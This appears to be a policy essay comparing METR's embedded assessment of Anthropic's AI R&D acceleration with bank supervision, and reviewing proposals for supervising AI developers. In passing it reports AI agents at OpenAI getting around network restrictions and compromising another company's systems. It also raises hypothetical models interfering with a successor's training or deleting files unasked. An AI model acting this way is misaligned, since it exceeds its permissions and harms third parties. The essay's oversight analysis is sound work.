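| Refusing a request | The bank normally has no right to | Anthropic could decline requests in the 2026 assessment |
| Conclusions about the company | Secret, unless a public order follows | Published by METR |
| Who decides what stays secret | The agency, within the law | Anthropic, within the contract |
| If the company ignores a criticism | Findings, poor ratings, restrictions, fines | METR can criticize it publicly |

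### Eleven weeks of evidence

METR published its most detailed findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. If each model helps to build the next one, the company's models could improve faster than anyone can check them.

The work began on August 12, before Amodei made his commitment, and ended on October 29. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of its "unprecedented access" to internal data. These data included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used, the test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as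 Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the result. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised the team.

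The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic calculates its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025, and the answer depended heavily on how it did so:

| Method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
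| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did before. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may be due to Anthropic's earlier figures being understated, or to its models being less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

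An outsider who saw only the released models could reasonably have argued that the pace of progress had not lastingly changed, because, as Mowshowitz explains, the public scores could be read as one jump with the Mythos model and the old pace otherwise. The unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. METR also knew when most Anthropic employees had gained access to each model, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the released ones. A bank examiner with access to internal reports has the same advantage over an analyst who waits for the quarterly accounts.

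The interviews helped METR interpret the numbers, much as examiners learn from asking several managers the same question. One researcher used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now tried far more of them with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for it to run, and the experiment may fail.

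AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR guessed it was about 80 percent by October 2026, although other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun increasing its training compute faster than before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half. He is concerned with a different use of computing power, the experiments in which researchers test their ideas. One model he uses is

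software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI makes research labor four times as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. But progress would speed up just as much if labor and computing power each grew 2.1 times, and AI's contribution would then be much smaller. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. That is plausible, but an incentive is only indirect evidence of what the company did. METR saw more of the direct evidence, and much of what it used to choose between the two explanations is not public.

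### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, while the October terms limited redactions to narrow categories, probably because the project began earlier. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

METR could tell readers this because it had kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. Keeping that right is part of a general approach to risk assessment that METR published on October 14. If METR had ten pieces of evidence and Anthropic removed the best six, the conclusion would appear to rest on the other four, and readers might dismiss it as weak. With METR's disclosure, they would know that it had stronger evidence, though they could not check it.

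METR also included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Arranged by question, the public and private parts compare roughly as follows:

| Question | What the public can read | What METR saw but could not publish |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are Anthropic's models improving? | Benchmark trends and their uncertainty | Key intermediate measures, and estimates of progress in Anthropic's methods |
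| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | An estimate of about 80 percent, and remarks from interviews | Some of the evidence for and against other explanations |
| Will it continue? | METR found no obvious bottleneck in the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

The last row matters most for anyone deciding what to do next. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding, which suggests that the acceleration could grow. Readers cannot find out how METR dealt with the possibility that a shortage of chips or good ideas will slow it down. Even the full file might not settle the question. METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

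Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, gave the same reason, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A description of a new training method, or an estimate of which methods had worked best, could obviously help a competitor. It is less clear that a rounded figure for the company's overall progress would help one.

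METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". No third party settles disputes between METR and Anthropic over redactions. When the FDIC redacted its crypto letters too heavily, by contrast, a judge read some of the originals and told the agency to try again. METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but it cannot quote the passage to prove that the redaction was unnecessary.

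The October terms may improve matters, since they narrow Anthropic's right to remove material. But the model design category could still be broad, depending on how the contract defines it. If it covers every estimate of how much Anthropic's methods have improved, a future assessment could lose much of the same evidence.

### A speed-up of 1.97

An estimate in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what readers lose when they see only the public version of a document. Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa quotes it, and acknowledged that it had become less sure of this. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

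METR read the private version. As Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the research speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the figure as about two rather than below two.

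The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.2. At 1.2 times its old rate of progress, a company does in one year what used to take 14.4 months. At 1.97 times, it does what used to take 23.6 months, about 11 days short of double.

Anthropic's own safety policy treats a doubling in the rate of progress as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Readers of the August report therefore wanted to know how close the company was to the threshold and how likely it was to have crossed it already.

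Suppose, for illustration, that an estimate like this has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the central estimate is 1.3, the chance that the true value exceeds 2 is about 1 percent. If it is 1.97, the chance is about 46 percent. A company could accurately write "not yet by a factor of 2" in both cases, although the second should worry readers far more. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the 46 percent somewhat, but the public did not see that reservation either.

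METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a judgment METR could not have based on the public sentence alone.

METR's November estimate of "about twice as fast" does not prove the August statement wrong, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with its progress up to October 2025. The August report, according to Benzinga, made the comparison with how fast the work would have gone without AI. If progress doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With Tadepalli's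 share of less than half, the factor would be below 1.4. A supervisor who wanted to enforce the threshold would first have to specify which comparison counts.

METR restored the missing number, 1.97, almost three months after the public report, and only because Anthropic allowed it. Anthropic could have redacted the number as non-public information. The delay is also more serious than it would be at most banks, because a company progressing at twice its old rate does in three months what used to take six.

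The gap between the public and private reports is a good reason to have someone outside Anthropic compare the two. Nobody outside government could make such a comparison for Silicon Valley Bank until after it failed. One gap does not show that Anthropic systematically hides bad news, and the company did give METR the evidence that made it look worse. On October 20, METR also published a review of the August report's section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend).

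### Can METR stay independent?

METR needs continued access to do this work, and the company it assesses can end that access. METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. A bank examiner may also face friction after irritating a bank, but the bank cannot end her agency's access.

METR's past behavior is the best evidence that it has not become lenient. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research. METR criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including its own tests,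 had shown that the model could not automate research in important fields.

METR published its original review along with an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report, so readers could see what METR had objected to before the company responded. Bank supervision has no equivalent, because outsiders cannot compare the first draft of an examiner's finding with the version her superiors approved.

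Another danger is that staff move between evaluators and developers. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Disclosure lets readers discount the findings, and the second reviewer gives some protection against bias. But senior bank examiners also have a one-year cooling-off period, which makes a promised job less valuable to them. METR could ask its staff to accept a similar delay, though this might make it harder to hire people whom AI developers also want, even though METR has recently raised a good deal of money.

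Anthropic considers an evaluator independent if it holds no shares in the company and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial criteria comfortably. Its operational independence is more doubtful, because it relies on the frontier AI developers it assesses for most of what it wants to see. Working with several companies helps, since losing one would not end METR's work. Anthropic can also turn to other evaluators, which gives the public more opinions but makes it easier for the company to replace a critic.

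### Six people and no power to insist

Six evaluators is about half the size of an average New York Fed team at one of its largest banks in 2014, and those teams could also call on specialists. Anthropic is much smaller and simpler than such a bank, so the comparison does not prove that six is too few. The November assessment took about 27 person-weeks, roughly half a year of one person's work, which was enough to investigate one question in depth. The job Amodei described is closer to following every training run, investigating incidents and checking the company's safety commitments, which would take more work.

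Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as staff, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator too. Repeatable tests would help with the redactions, because a second evaluator with access could run them and see whether it got the same result as METR.

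The arrangement's most serious weakness is that METR cannot insist on a check, and this has already affected its work. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion. It may have had good reasons, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work. But Amodei presented embedded evaluators as the way to verify commitments to slow down, and a pledge to move resources from capabilities to safety would be hard to verify without knowing how computing power is divided. An OCC examiner could demand comparable figures from a bank, such as how it divides its staff between lending and risk management.

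Anthropic can answer that it has given METR far more access than any law required, and that METR found the access better than it had expected. Anthropic's staff also spoke frankly enough to disagree with one another about how much AI was speeding them up. A company that volunteers access may be more open than one facing an inspector with power to punish it, as the argument from candor holds. But this openness may last only as long as the results are tolerable. Anthropic can least be relied on to keep granting access when METR discovers something the company badly wants to keep private, which is also when that access is most valuable.

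Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see METR's full report. A subpoena could reveal the redacted evidence once, at least to members of a committee, but it would not give evaluators a right to future data. Critics of voluntary oversight also want evaluators to have the power to stop dangerous work, which METR lacks.

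In September, OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. It has given METR access for particular projects, including a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have begun an ongoing arrangement like Anthropic's.

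## Proposals for a bank-style supervisor of AI developers

Within days of Amodei's September proposal, Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean who studies bank supervision, objected that METR can criticize Anthropic in public but cannot order it to do anything. Bank supervisors can order a bank to give up a line of business, stop growing or replace its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. Hill thought evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions. Her remarks to CNBC appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

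Other proposals would give supervisors more power. The proposals differ in who supervises, who pays, what the supervisors may see, what they may stop, and what they must publish or keep secret.

### Wills: no large training run without supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that legislators forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepts government supervision. Similarly, a company needs a charter to take deposits, and a chartered bank must accept government examination.

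The supervisors would be public servants. They would receive regular reports on a developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could ask for more whenever something worried them. They could also read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at any level. According to 凤凰网科技, Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, gave CNBC a reason for such access. Outside tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, he said, but judging the whole system may require its instructions, tools, permissions and logs.

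At first, the supervisors Wills proposes would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to the others. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a model's deployment, require changes to it or, in extreme cases, revoke the developer's license. Wills prefers this discretion to detailed rules because the technology changes too fast for rules to stay relevant, and because many of the worst risks are still speculative.

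In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), he recommends supervision only when three conditions are met: no other kind of regulation would work, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. He believes frontier AI meets all three. The last condition is the hardest to be sure of because there is no agreed measure of how safe an AI model is, whereas a bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a legal minimum.

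Supervisors have good reason to watch developers continuously instead of inspecting them before each release. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, and during that time someone could steal the model, or the model could interfere with the training of its successor. An inspection just before release would come too late to prevent either. Examiners who follow one company for years also learn what is normal there, and an open-ended right to ask questions is harder to game than a fixed list of tests.

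Continuous supervision is expensive, so governments reserve it for industries with few companies and the potential for very damaging accidents. The United States has 54 nuclear power plants and eight banking groups under the Fed's most intensive supervision. Perhaps three to six US companies train models at the frontier. If cheaper computing raised that number to 50, assigning a supervisory team to each company might no longer be practical.

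This approach also makes capture more likely. The supervisors have wide discretion, spend years with the same people, and do most of their work in secret. Wills suggests many safeguards:

- rotating supervisors at least every five years
- moving their work out of the company's offices
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised
- examining the same issue at several companies at once
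- giving overlapping powers to more than one agency
- having other organizations review the supervisors' work
- hiring people with different views, and appointing a devil's advocate

The banking evidence supports a second agency more strongly than it supports rotating examiners, and there are so few developers that a supervisor would soon run out of companies to rotate them to. Making examiners wait several years before joining a developer, compared with one year for senior bank examiners, would deter recruits who could earn far more at a developer.

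Wills acknowledges the pay gap but hopes that public service and the authority to make important decisions will attract talented people. That works for some bank examiners, but the Fed still relied on one person to cover interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank.

Wills also worries that the supervisors' mission could expand until they lose sight of the most serious risks. Privacy and discrimination are real problems with AI, and legislators will be tempted to assign them to an agency that already has staff inside the companies. He would confine supervision to the most capable systems and the gravest dangers. SVB illustrates the risk of a broad mission, since almost half of its open supervisory findings had little to do with its collapse.

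In his summary, Wills leaves open who would pay for supervision and what the supervisors would publish. Two professors at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School address some of these questions in an op-ed quoted in a hostile blog post, *Experts Everywhere* (2026). They want an AI supervisor funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be partly insulated from daily politics. The professors also value confidentiality, because banks tell supervisors things they could never safely make public.

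The blogger answers that federal employees leak and that the government is bad at keeping out Chinese spies. The long intrusion into the OCC's email supports this concern, but it is a better argument for leaving secrets on the developer's premises than for having no supervisor. Political misuse is at least as worrying. A president who can fire the agency's leaders can press them to go easy on a friendly company or delay an unfriendly one. Protecting the staff helps only if leaders who overrule them have to explain why, at least to someone outside the agency.

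### Rosenbacke and colleagues: a contract with a power to stop

Wills's plan needs a new law, whereas Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose starting with a contract. They welcome Anthropic's embedded evaluators but argue that the company's plan lacks three features that make bank supervision work: a bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

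The point about pay needs a qualification. National banks do fund the OCC, but through compulsory fees, and the important safeguard is that they cannot withhold the money. METR depends on Anthropic for access, not for money. Independent pay would therefore help a commercial evaluator more than it would help METR, while a right to escalate and a power to act would address METR's main weakness.

Under the plan, participating developers would pay into a common fund, which an independent body would administer. The fund would pay for a team inside each developer with the same access as an employee. If the team had a concern, it would take it to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop three things:

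- a training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a set level of capability
- the use of autonomous AI agents outside a contained test environment

The third item is a response to an incident at OpenAI, in which AI agents got around network restrictions during internal training and tests and compromised parts of another company's systems. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July.

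The plan would also give the supervisor more information than the public. Developers would record each important decision, who made it, the evidence and any objections. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary of who was responsible, whether anyone objected, and what happened. If a manager overrode a warning, the summary would name the manager, but only the supervisor would see the name of the person who gave the warning. The company could withhold something from the summary only for a stated reason and period, and could never hide that the record existed. Bank customers, by contrast, normally cannot find out that a supervisory finding exists.

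Developers would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. Suppose a developer builds a model every 90 days and one team reviews each model in 60. If AI cuts the building time to 45 days and reviews still take 60, the team falls another 15 days behind with every model. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not claim that any particular ratio of build time to review time is safe. They want each developer to say in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step, and the two times would show whether the developer is under pressure to skip those checks.

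A developer could immediately publish its numbers and a list of who holds which powers, without anyone else's agreement. The power to stop is harder to introduce, because a company that accepts it alone may fall behind its rivals. The plan therefore delays this power until a set number of developers have signed.

Even then, a contract is weakest when the supervisor most needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw, restructure, or move to another country. They point out that bank supervision also began by agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, a club of banks that settled payments among themselves, examined its members and could expel them. An expelled bank lost access to a service it needed, but AI developers have no such club, so the plan relies on investors, insurers, cloud providers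 and customers to insist on supervision. They might do so after a disaster, but there is little sign yet that they would turn away a leading developer. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that lasting oversight will require a law.

Three of the four people behind the plan disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in developers keeping more records. The plan also relies heavily on the supervisor's judgment. The supervisor could disrupt safe work by setting the threshold for a stop too low, or let dangerous work through by setting it too high. The plan therefore includes a right of appeal, limits on emergency stops, and a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act. Such a record would have been useful at SVB, where supervisors spent months discussing measures they never took.

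### Americans for Responsible Innovation: examiners on the Fed's model

The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, comes closest to copying the Fed. Under its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the government would do most of the checking itself and accredit private verifiers to help. Developers would choose some of these verifiers, and the government would assign others. In ARI's *The Frontier Scenario*, Morgan Plummer, who works on policy at the group, shows how this might work at a fictional company.

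The law automatically covers the company, Unicorn AI, when its spending and computing power pass fixed thresholds. The company files a safety framework that covers five kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The government checks that the framework meets minimum standards and publishes it. A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners is then stationed at the company. They can read its test results and records of who reported which problem to whom, but the company does not need their approval for its research or products.

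In the story, the AI developer Unicorn must notify the government 45 days before it starts using a new model internally. A separate federal team has 30 days to test the model, with its safeguards removed, on government-controlled systems. The team gets further with cyberattacks than Unicorn's own testers did and concludes that the model has crossed a danger threshold in the company's framework. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, which Unicorn has seven days to answer. Unicorn suspends internal use of the model while it fixes the problem. An emergency order is available for severe and imminent harm, but isn't needed in this case.

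Unicorn has to stop because it wrote the threshold into its own framework, and the government holds it to that. This makes arbitrary decisions less likely, since the company knows beforehand what will trigger a stop, but it also gives the company a reason to write lenient thresholds or make its tests easier. When SVB was failing its liquidity test, it changed the test's assumptions, and its measured shortfall shrank. Publishing the framework would make it harder to change the threshold quietly, but only the examiners would see the calculations used to decide whether a model has crossed it.

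The plan also does not require government approval for training runs. The OpenAI incident happened partly during training, before any deployment that would have triggered a government test. Examiners inside the company might have noticed the strange traffic and asked about it, but the plan would have given them no ordinary power to halt the training.

Most of what the examiners learn would stay secret, including the dispute over the model. Every quarter, Unicorn tells the government in confidence how much of its research is done by AI and how much of AI's output a human reviews. The examiners file their own estimates, so a large gap between their figures and Unicorn's would reveal a problem. The public gets only a report on all the developers combined, which could show that human review is declining across the industry, but not at which company.

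This is very close to bank secrecy and has the same drawback. If the examiners accepted a weak fix at Unicorn, outsiders would have no way to know. Plummer's story does not test this, because its examiners are competent and the company cooperates.

The number of staff looks manageable. Unicorn is the twelfth company under the law, and if all twelve had teams of this size, the government would need 120 to 144 examiners, plus the specialists who test the models. In 2014, the New York Fed had 189 staff assigned to its largest firms. But the AI examiners would need skills that developers pay heavily for, and ARI's scenario relies on a national laboratory with special powers over hiring and pay. Staffing would matter even more under a plan published by OpenAI, in which a government center tests models but cannot block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's review of the plan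 (2026) points out that the center's influence would depend on its staff.

Wills's plan, the contract and ARI's plan compare as follows:

| | Wills | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises | Public servants | A team inside each developer, backed by an independent body | Federal examiners inside the company and a separate federal testing team |
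| Who pays | Not specified in the summary | A common fund that developers pay into | Not specified in the scenario, though the developer provides computing power for the tests |
| What they may see | Internal documents, meetings, test results and staff at any level | Whatever an employee can see, and the full record of decisions | Internal tests and reports, and the model without its safeguards |
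| What they may stop | Deployment; they can also revoke the license | Large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents outside a test environment | Use of a model that crosses the developer's own published threshold; other uses in an emergency |
| What the public learns | Not specified in the summary | Who made each important decision, whether anyone objected, and the outcome | Each developer's safety framework, and totals for the whole industry |

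Hill's other criticism, that continuous supervision could protect the leading developers from competition, applies to all three. Supervision is costly, and large companies can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. Thresholds based on spending or computing power would spare small developers at first, but those developers would face the full cost just as they began to catch up.

### An industry body under government oversight

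A rival design is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees stockbrokers in the United States. Brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Thomas (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, says he proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for such a body to start work before the end of the year.

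A private body could pay more than the civil service and hire faster, which would help with the shortage of experts. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, warn of conflicts of interest when an industry funds its own overseer. This problem is worse for AI than for brokers because fewer firms would share the cost. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them provide much of its budget. If five AI developers split the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the money and would probably expect a say in how the body spent it.

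The public might also learn less. FINRA is not a government agency, so FOIA does not cover its internal files. A similar body for AI would publish only what its own rules or the government agency overseeing it required.

### What the government had done by December 2026

The US government has so far relied on promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, is voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It provides for four layers of controls, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,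 described the terms as inviting the companies to police themselves.

On December 3 the White House announced that the companies would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start before they know the standards they must check. The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement Hill compared to a compliance department.

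Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Otherwise they differ considerably:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
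- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

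The SAFE AI Act is the closest of the three to bank supervision, because the evaluators would work for the government and the developer could not dismiss them. The MONITOR Act is more like drug approval, in which the regulator makes one important decision before a product reaches the public. An approval requirement is easier to enforce, but on its own it would not cover a model the developer keeps for itself.

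A regulator in the Commerce Department would need legal authority to keep what it learned confidential. FOIA's exemption for examination records covers only agencies that supervise financial institutions. Another exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information, which would cover much of what a developer hands over, but it applies less clearly to an examiner's opinion of the developer. Officials could try to withhold that opinion as part of their internal deliberations, but that protection is narrower and may not cover a final conclusion. Congress could resolve this by extending the banking exemption to AI, but that would also bring in nearly all of bank secrecy. It could instead protect trade secrets and security details and require the regulator to publish its main conclusions after a set time.

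### Amodei's principles for a law

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Anthropic had already admitted embedded evaluators voluntarily, but Amodei wanted legislation to cover them and to give government the power that METR lacks.

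Parekh's newsletter article *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) summarizes the details. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block a training run or a release. The evaluators inside the companies would check that safety practices work as described. A qualified agency could also hold back a model that became too capable for its safeguards. Parekh considers the combination close to a license to train.

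Developers would disclose serious incidents publicly but give the sensitive details only to independent evaluators or regulators, an arrangement more open than bank supervision.

Amodei also wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. He has reason to worry, since his company would be among the first that a hostile official could target. The FDIC's crypto letters show how an agency can privately stop a business without issuing an order. Requiring the regulator to give written reasons, meet a deadline and face an appeal would make this harder. These requirements should also cover requests to "pause", or officials could avoid the process by making a request instead of issuing an order.

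Anthropic had already proposed a federal framework in June that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The framework would also rate evaluators and assign them to companies, so that developers couldn't choose the most lenient one. This is a better safeguard than a ban on financial ties alone, because an evaluator chosen by a company has a reason to please that company even if it owns no shares in it.

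Anthropic's position on state law is less clear. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill that resembled the FRONTIER Act but was tougher on some points and softer on others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than no bill. According to Parekh, Amodei wrote in his November essay that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

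Prospects for a law improved after the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. However, the president can veto a bill, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that the White House may be unreceptive. Leicht, in *Send Them In*, cautions that hastily written proposals could do much more harm than good. He also fears that if governments wait too long, they will no longer be able to intervene selectively and will have to choose between letting AI development continue and shutting it down.

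Even a law passed quickly would take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028. If Anthropic kept improving its models at the pace METR estimated in November, by then it would have made as much further progress as it used to make in three years.

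## Do the reasons for bank secrecy hold for AI developers?

If Congress puts government evaluators inside AI developers, it will have to decide what the evaluators may publish. It could copy the secrecy rules for bank examiners, but the arguments for those rules depend on facts about banks, and some of those facts are not true of AI developers.

### Runs

The reason for secrecy most specific to banking, that disclosure could start a run, largely does not apply to AI developers because they have no depositors. Depositors in a run need to withdraw their money before others do, but an AI developer's customers have no similar need to leave first. If evaluators publish a finding that a company's coding agent sometimes deletes files without asking, some customers will switch to another company's agent, but their leaving does not harm those who stay.

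Investors are a closer parallel to bank depositors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that profits in the AI industry may be years away, so some developers must keep raising money. A bad finding just before a funding round could be expensive. But shareholders cannot demand their money back from the company. They can only sell their shares to someone else, so the company keeps its cash and has time to respond. A finding could perhaps ruin a developer if its lenders or its suppliers of computing power refused further credit, though that would probably take weeks or months. No studies appear to have measured how customers or share prices react to critical safety findings, so the size of the effect is a guess.

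A falling share price is a poor reason for secrecy, since securities law typically makes listed companies other than banks disclose findings as important as those that bank supervisors keep confidential. According to Advisor Perspectives' *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (2024), 18 large banks had 221 open supervisory findings between them in June 2023, up from 157 a year earlier, and about half of the banks lacked a satisfactory rating. Investors could not find out which banks these were. The danger of runs may justify this secrecy for banks, but listed AI developers have no comparable justification.

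The usual advice on when to disclose also changes for AI developers. In Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, Chaigneau recommends that regulators disclose information about individual banks only in a crisis. A supervisor of AI developers has no reason to wait for one, since a warning is most useful while someone can still prevent the accident.

Slow and weak market reactions make publication safer, but they also limit what it can achieve. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a developer that may not prioritize outside customers, and such a company would have few customers to lose if findings about it were published.

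### Candor

Like bank examiners, AI evaluators depend on what people tell them. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, expect that employees may tell evaluators working in their office more than they would put in a formal document, perhaps including worries they have not raised with management. Publication could make employees more guarded, but evaluators can often protect them by publishing a fault without saying who mentioned it. Some employees may say more if they expect publication, because they have failed to get the fault fixed any other way.

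Managers have more to fear from the finding itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that publicity could hurt the companies that volunteer for scrutiny while sparing those that refuse it, so fewer companies might volunteer, or those that do might give less access. Confidentiality agreements only partly solve this problem, because courts can still order disclosure. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

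An invented example makes the argument more precise. It uses the same reasoning about incentives as Prescott's *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008). Suppose an AI developer knows about a flaw in its safeguards. Reporting the flaw costs the company C. If it hides the flaw, the evaluator finds it anyway with probability p, and the company then pays a penalty F. A company that cares only about cost reports the flaw when

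C < p × F, which is the same as p > C ÷ F

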